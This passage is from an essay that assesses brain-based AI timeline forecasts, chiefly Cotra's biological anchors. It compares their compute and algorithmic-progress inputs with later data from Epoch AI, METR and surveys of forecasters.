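Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that this gives digital systems a great advantage over people. Two brains are wired differently, so the strength of a synapse in one would be of no use in the other, even if someone could read it out. People have to share knowledge by describing it, and Hinton estimates that a typical sentence holds about 100 bits. At 16 bits per number, the copies of a Beam-sized model exchange as much information at each step as 160 billion such sentences. Dictating one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses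 at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second would take a person more than 300,000 years.

Hinton is right about the difference in capacity, but his comparison overstates the difference in how much useful information is shared. A short sentence such as "Those berries are poisonous" could save the listener's life, whereas most of the trillion numbers are small, noisy adjustments. People also learn in parallel, and one book can teach millions of readers.

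Merging also shortens training without reducing the data needed. A thousand copies finish sooner because together they go through a thousand times as many examples at once. A single child couldn't use that much experience, so the machine's speed depends partly on having data that a child would never get.

### What limits the speed?

Adding copies of the model eventually stops speeding up training. If a cluster divides a fixed number of examples among more copies, each copy does less arithmetic per step but still receives nearly two numbers per parameter, so the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Developers can also split up individual layers, or put different layers on different chips, but these methods also require communication between chips.

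The number of examples in a step can't grow indefinitely either. Averaging over more examples gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but four times as many examples only halve the random error. Once the estimate is good enough, training has to apply the change before it can calculate the next one. Some steps must therefore happen one after another, and within each step the signal has to pass through the layers in order.

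For a run lasting three months on the chips and methods of 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate these thresholds:

- Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data begins to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity.
- With specialised high-speed connections between machines, this point moves to about 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Above about 10³¹ FLOP, the run can't finish in time however many chips it uses, because of the delays in passing signals along.

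In 2024, the first threshold was a hundred times larger than the biggest training run up to then. Training compute was growing 4.2-fold a year, so they expected training runs to reach it in about three years. They expected the last threshold to take about seven years, although at that growth rate it would take closer to eight.

A rough calculation with round numbers shows where a limit like the last one comes from. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and that a signal needs at least 20 microseconds to cross each one, once forwards and once backwards. Suppose also that a step can make good use of only 4 million tokens, and that a model needs 20 tokens of training data per parameter:

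- Shortest possible step: 100 × 2 × 20 microseconds = 4 milliseconds
- Steps in three months: 7.8 million seconds ÷ 0.004 ≈ 2 billion
- Training data: 2 billion × 4 million = 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens
- Largest model: 8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters
- Training compute: 6 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

The close match with the published limit is partly luck, since other reasonable inputs would change the answer by a factor of ten or more. But the calculation doesn't use the number of chips. A longer run would help, because six months would allow twice the data and a model twice as large, and so four times the compute.

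Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could raise the limits by at most two orders of magnitude. To raise them further, developers would need methods that make good use of more examples per step, or models with fewer, wider layers. The brain is very wide and fairly shallow. If each neuron in a chain takes about 10 milliseconds, a signal passes through only about 25 of them in a typical quarter-second reaction.

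These limits matter for Cotra's larger anchors, though not for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Her short-horizon median is 10³¹ FLOP, and in her forecast the medium-horizon requirement never falls below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If her numbers were right, even a developer with enough money might need a run much longer than three months.

Slow feedback is a different kind of limit. A program can often check code in seconds. In Beam's reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, or about 40 every second. If they had averaged ten minutes each, they would have added up to about 1,900 years of practice. But a system learning to grow cells that take two weeks to develop would need almost four years for a hundred rounds of experiments, if each round depended on the result of the last. Running more copies would let it try more variations in each round, but wouldn't shorten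 the two-week wait.

Cotra's long horizons raise the same problem. Cotra expected that a model with a long horizon would have to run at thousands of forward passes a second, because training would otherwise take too long. At a thousand times human speed, a year of experience takes about nine hours, so 10,000 steps of one year each would still take ten years if they had to run in sequence. That speed is possible only in a simulation or on tasks that the model can do entirely on a computer, because a developer who trains on real companies or real patients has to wait for the results.

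### The years before a training run

A training run that takes a month may depend on decades of research. Researchers popularised backpropagation in the 1980s, and the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, dates from 2017. Someone using today's chips with the methods of 2010 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and still produce a model that can do very little.

Before a run, developers also spend time testing data and settings on small models, because a bad choice could waste an expensive run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work, not on the final training of models it released. These experiments partly depend on one another, so a larger cluster can't speed them up as easily as it speeds up the arithmetic of a single run.

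## How well have brain-based forecasts done, and do their critics explain the errors?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10¹³ operations a second to match a human brain. He expected both supercomputers of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with this prediction. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s, earlier than Moravec predicted, and the fastest reached 10¹⁵ by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

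Moravec's date did not account for the compute needed for training, but that explains only part of the error. Using his figure for the brain's computing power, a billion seconds of learning comes to 10²² FLOP. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do that in under four months, so somebody could have paid for it by 2010, but nobody knew what program to run.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. At the 2020 price of V100 chips, $1,000 bought roughly a thousandth of that. His forecast of human-level AI in 2029 could still prove right, and some forecasters now expect a similar date. If it does, the price of brain-level computing power can't have had much effect on when human-level AI arrived.

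### Which of Cotra's numbers were right?

Nobody can check Cotra's forecast yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and her median year is more than two decades away, but her inputs are easier to check.

Cotra's assumptions allowed for a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for an actual run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The two figures are close, given that the largest runs in 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's warning that her own hardware price forecasts were the numbers most likely to be "knowably mistaken".

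Cotra did much worse on algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected them to improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and they improved by a factor of about 3. She expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Alexander applies to Cotra a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to let AI speed up its own development.

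Effective compute was expected to grow 3.6 times a year. Physical compute alone grew by about that much in Epoch AI's data, but its expected growth was about 2.8 times a year (3.6 divided by 1.3), so that forecast was also somewhat too low.

The effect on the date is easy to calculate if the rates stay constant. Suppose that training starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and has to reach 3 × 10³⁴, the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor:

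| Assumption | Physical compute, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, on Alexander's figures | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 21 | 2041 |
| Correct only physical compute | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17 | 2037 |
| Correct only algorithms | 2.8× | 3× | 8.4× | 12 | 2032 |
| Correct both | 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 11 | 2031 |

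Most of the ten-year difference comes from algorithms, as Alexander says, but his figure of 3.6 a year simplifies what Cotra assumed. Her figures for 2025 imply that physical compute would grow about fivefold a year until then. After that, her rates for prices, budgets and algorithms multiply to only about 2.6 a year, which is one reason her median was 2050 rather than 2041. Crox's own figures for Davidson's model were about 2.5 expected and 12 observed.

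Correcting the growth rates also has less effect if her other assumptions stay in place. She thought better algorithms could reduce the medium-horizon requirement by at most a factor of a thousand. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year, it would reach that limit by 2026, and any further progress would have to come from physical compute. Growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, physical compute would reach the reduced requirement of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in about 2035.

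Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's work, the new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. So roughly half of the correction came from his judgment, based on what AI could already do, that the target was closer than Davidson had thought.

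### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra started from the image-recognition study described earlier, in which algorithms for matching a 2012 network improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, but she chose a slower rate of 1.3. In the calculation above, using 1.7 would have brought the date forward from 2041 to 2037. Her adjustment therefore caused almost half of the error from underestimating algorithmic progress, and her choice of evidence caused the rest.

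She had few other estimates to choose from. Alexander quotes her summary of an older study of six fields, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. Even the fast end of that range is an improvement of only 1.9 times a year. Alexander thinks the image study misled her because matching the 2012 network had become easy, with most of the simple improvements already made, while the frontier had much more room to improve.

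Later estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to efficiency growing 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, those rates give dates between 2029 and 2034 in the simple calculation.

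There is also some doubt about what the number measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. When the researchers tested improvements one at a time on small models and added estimates for others, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from methods such as the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

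If that is right, forecasters can't treat algorithmic progress and physical compute as separate factors to multiply, because a slowdown in building data centres would also reduce the gains from algorithms. The figure of 3 times a year describes the recent past at the frontier fairly well, but it is much weaker evidence about a decade in which compute grows more slowly.

So far there is little sign of such a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by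 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Where do today's models stand on Cotra's scale?

Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimated for a human lifetime, and about a 20,000th of the 10³¹ FLOP in her short-horizon median. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing 3.6 times a year, it would have reached roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the autumn of 2026, still far above the lifetime estimate and far below the short-horizon median.

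Cotra's anchors, however, assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years, Grok 4's training compute would be equivalent to about 240 times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or roughly 10²⁹ FLOP. That would be more than the 10²⁸ FLOP that Cotra's adjustments gave for the lifetime anchor, but only about 1/80 of the short-horizon median.

The raw lifetime figure has failed for current methods, since several models have exceeded it without becoming transformative. Cotra expected this, so she raised the anchor's median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. That adjusted figure has been only partly tested. In a passage quoted by Hadshar, she says that if the requirement was already that low, algorithms would probably have less room to reduce it further, so applying the full factor of 240 may count too heavily against this anchor. Byrnes's version of the lifetime anchor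 has not been ruled out either, because it assumes a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has written yet.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

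Alexander takes results of this kind as ruling out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet they aren't general AI. This mixes up two meanings of "horizon". METR uses the word for the length of a task that a finished model can complete, while Cotra uses it for the amount of experience a model needs to get one learning signal during training. A language model gets a signal after every word, so its horizon in her sense is well under a second during most of its training, yet once trained it may write a program that would take a person all day. Her short-horizon anchor also can't have failed yet, because it needs at least 80 times more effective compute than anybody is known to have used.

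If anything, METR's results favour the short-horizon anchor over the longer ones. Cotra gave most weight to the medium horizon because she thought a model might need hours or days of experience for each useful lesson. Today's models learn some lessons from tasks of that length, but they need relatively few such lessons. Beam, the Reflection AI model described earlier, made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in its reinforcement learning stage. Cotra's central values require about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ lessons, six million times as many. That fits her suggestion that a model could learn most of what it needs over short horizons and then add a small number of long lessons.

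This evidence has serious limits. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can often check the result, and a model that finishes half of them is still far from being a reliable employee. METR also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Results of this kind cannot show whether a model could run a research programme for a year, which is the ability for which the long-horizon anchor seems most plausible. The evolution anchor is also untested, although it is hard to see why anyone would need 10⁴¹ FLOP if models do a day's skilled work with around 10²⁹.

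### Do brains and machines use computation too differently?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He argues that brains and AI systems turn computation into intelligence by different processes, so measuring how much one uses is very little help in estimating how much the other needs. He thinks people can sometimes foresee an invention, as they did with aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but can almost never say when it will come. For separate reasons, he also thought Cotra's date was too late. According to *Biological Anchors*, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

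One calculation strongly supports him. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. At a person's reading speed of four words a second, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Cotra's central value for a transformative model was 10¹⁶, or 20,000 times higher. V4-Pro can write working computer code, but its figure is only about five times the 10¹¹ she used for her video game example, a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's.

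The comparison is flawed because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a question, and it isn't clear how many subjective seconds those words should count as. V4-Pro also can't control a body, a task that takes up much of a mouse's brain. But on language and code, the size of an animal's brain has been a very poor guide to what a network of similar size can do.

V4-Pro's size and its roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training also fall in the range where Cotra thought the lifetime anchor was most plausible. She thought such a small model was quite unlikely to be transformative, and V4-Pro hasn't been, but it has got much further than the comparison with brains suggested.

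Yudkowsky was less accurate in expecting a change of approach that would make the calculation irrelevant and that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could capture. Alexander says that no such change had happened as of early 2026, and that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and from improvements that act as a multiplier on it. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a looser argument that either deep learning would work quickly and bring AI before 2050, which now looks more likely, or researchers would have decades to find something better.

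Cotra was therefore right that compute would drive progress, and Yudkowsky was probably right that the brain would be a poor guide to how much compute would be needed. Cotra's forecasts of budgets and of the size of the largest training run have held up best, and neither used the brain estimates.

### A forecast that rests on a few numbers

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's long and careful model came down to an assumption that hardware would keep improving. The model's probability was 34% with no improvement in hardware, 52% with an improvement of about 900 times, and 78%, Cotra's figure for 2100, with an improvement of about nine million times.

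Those numbers are weaker evidence than nostalgebraist thought. The first three orders of magnitude of improvement add 18 percentage points and the next four add 26. Each order of magnitude therefore adds about 6 points, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold change in available compute has a similar effect whether it comes from hardware, spending or algorithms.

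Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right in spirit. Nostalgebraist had warned, almost as an aside, that the result also depended on Cotra's forecast for algorithms, which she had based on one paper. This was a very good criticism, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year, while an error in a starting quantity shifts the date only once. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error about the brain changes the date by about one year, while Cotra's error about algorithms changes it by nine years.

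The same arithmetic means that a forecaster can get a reasonable date from almost any anchor if growth is fast enough. If effective compute grew by a constant 10.7 times a year from 2020, it would pass the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium one in 2031 and the long one in 2035. But reaching the long-horizon median would take more than 10³¹ FLOP of physical compute, the point at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think delays between chips would stop a three-month run from finishing. Growth can't continue at this rate for long, and when it slows, the size of the requirement will matter again.

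Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's forecast as overconfident because she gave wide distributions to the training requirement but used single values for the halving times of hardware prices and of the compute that algorithms require. Alexander notes that Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed.

If Cotra had used a distribution for algorithmic progress, with equal chances of 1.3 and 3 times a year, and had changed nothing else in the calculation above, the date for the medium-horizon anchor would have been 2041 or 2032 with equal probability. She could still have named a year in between, but readers would have seen that an input she had hardly researched could move the date by nearly a decade.

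Cotra's main forecast had a median of 2050, but she also published aggressive and conservative versions, with medians of 2040 and 2090. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18% in the main version, 45% in the aggressive one and 2% in the conservative one. The 2050 median alone leaves out most of this range. Still, Hobbhahn seems right that the main version was too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance of arrival as early as today's median forecasts.

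### Can averaging rescue doubtful anchors?

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out. The evolution anchor pulls the date later, the lifetime anchor pulls it earlier, and the average ends up near the medium horizon, which he considers the most plausible.

Some of his critics replied in 2026 that this gets averaging wrong. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is only slightly off. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the typical error in their product is a factor of about 4.7, because some of the errors cancel. But if one of the five is meaningless, so is the product. Similarly, averaging across anchors makes sense if at least one of them is roughly right and the forecaster doesn't know which. On this view, an anchor that consists mostly of the activity of worms should make people doubt the judgment of whoever chose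 it and the other anchors.

The critics compare the brain-based forecast to an economist's forecast of 2.5% growth, with a range that runs from the end of the world to gifts from visiting aliens. The middle figure might be sensible, but nobody would trust it more just because the extremes balance.

This is a fair objection to Alexander's argument. If removing an anchor barely changes the average, the forecast is stable but could still be wrong. The objection is less convincing as an explanation of what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. The largest error measured so far was in the rate of algorithmic progress, and even perfect anchors would not have corrected it. The doubtful anchors may also have caused a large error, but nobody can measure that until somebody builds a transformative model.

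The critics' other argument concerns reasoning models, which began to appear in late 2024. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they use much more compute when they run. The critics estimate that GPT-5's training used at most about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, while each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Yet GPT-5 was a big improvement. The critics conclude that the method changed in just the way Yudkowsky had predicted.

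Epoch AI (2026) agrees that reasoning models helped AI capabilities accelerate in 2025. Alexander accepts that something changed in 2024 but thinks the change was too small to explain an error of decades.

METR's figures allow a rough check. Before the acceleration, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to about two hours by March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. The result was at least 16 hours, eight times as long. That is three more doublings, which would have taken another 21 months at the old rate. Even if reasoning models caused the whole difference, they had brought progress forward by a little under two years at that point, or somewhat more if the true figure was well above 16 hours. Alexander is right that this explains only a small part of the gap between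 2050 and the early 2030s.

The gain may also be hard to repeat. A developer can make a model think ten or a hundred times longer, but every user then pays for the extra computation, whereas the developer pays for training once. At some point the extra computation costs more than hiring a person.

### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's forecast but still found it useful. He writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that transformative AI almost certainly won't arrive through one gigantic run of trial and error on long tasks. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy first, bringing in money, data and researchers, until some combination of them can automate science. Cotra's calculation leaves out this process. But Karnofsky argues that it would be at least mildly surprising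 if nobody had built transformative AI by 2060, because on her projections developers could by then afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems.

He turned this into three probabilities, each with a range outside which he would find it hard to understand somebody's view:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
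|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objects that Yudkowsky writes as if the forecast depended on AI arriving through modern machine learning. An upper bound on the arrival date doesn't depend on that, since a better method would only make AI come sooner. He concedes that Cotra's work wouldn't change the mind of someone who expects AI soon for other reasons.

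The best defence of the anchors is to treat them as upper bounds, and it works fairly well. If a very large amount of computation would probably be enough, and it will be affordable by some year, then that year is a reasonable late estimate. Yudkowsky replied that a number with no real connection to the problem can't serve as a bound either, because the true requirement might as easily be above it as below. That objection is somewhat weaker now, because since 2020 more compute has kept producing more capable systems, and those systems have done well with much less than the anchors require.

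The bound has not held up as an argument against early dates. Karnofsky used the anchors partly for this purpose, and had little sympathy for anybody who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. He argued that if long-horizon tasks mattered, the compute wouldn't be available in time, and that even if it was, 15 years might be too short to create the right training data. Many careful forecasters now put that chance above 50%. An upper limit on the compute required doesn't show that AI can't come sooner, and he would have done better to use it only for the later dates.

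In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that Cotra's forecast was more likely to be too cautious than too aggressive, and that her treatment of long tasks was definitely too cautious. He still kept his own dates close to hers because he thought an extraordinary claim needed extra evidence.

### How the dates have moved

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She said the change came mostly from further thought and discussion, not from new events. Some critics suspect that social pressure had steered her original forecast towards a date that sounded respectable. They argue that because she took off a decade through several separate changes, and not simply by raising the rate of algorithmic progress, a reasonable person could have set other inputs differently in 2020. Alexander came to doubt this, since the image study was almost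 the only evidence she had on algorithms and most of her other inputs were close to correct. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier contests, and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, such as the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median answers into her model. This gives a probability of transformative AI of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 in her original.

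The superforecasters, who had excellent general records, thus produced a later date than Cotra's just before the evidence moved towards an earlier one. By 2023, new estimates from Epoch AI had already shown some of their answers to be inaccurate, although they had made their forecasts two years after Cotra and for a nearer date. The question on algorithms also asked about image recognition, the measure that had misled her. The superforecasters' overall view was more sceptical than the model's output. In the main tournament, they gave a median probability of 2.75% that economic growth would exceed 15% by 2100, while the experts gave 19%.

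Forecasters in 2026 mostly start from what AI systems can do. Some, like Crox, estimate the share of AI research that models can already automate and ask how much additional effective compute it would take to automate the rest. Others extend METR's trend in task length until it reaches a length they think would be enough. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters whom Alexander cites, guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development when it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months.

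A working month of about 170 hours is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Counting from March 2026, models would reach a month of work in early 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one. They would reach three months of work in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in late 2028 at the slower one.

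This method has a big advantage over the brain anchors, because it starts from something people can measure and correct every few months. But nobody knows what length of task is long enough, just as nobody knew the effective horizon in Cotra's model. The measurements also become unreliable at the point where the forecast begins. The trend has depended on rapid growth in compute, so it would probably slow if that growth slowed.

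The resulting dates still differ by decades. Alexander says serious opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

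The experts' 2050 is the same year Cotra chose in 2020, but the questions were different. Cotra asked when a model could transform the economy, while the experts were asked when AI would outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could do most of the work of AI research, and change the world a great deal, years before it met that standard.
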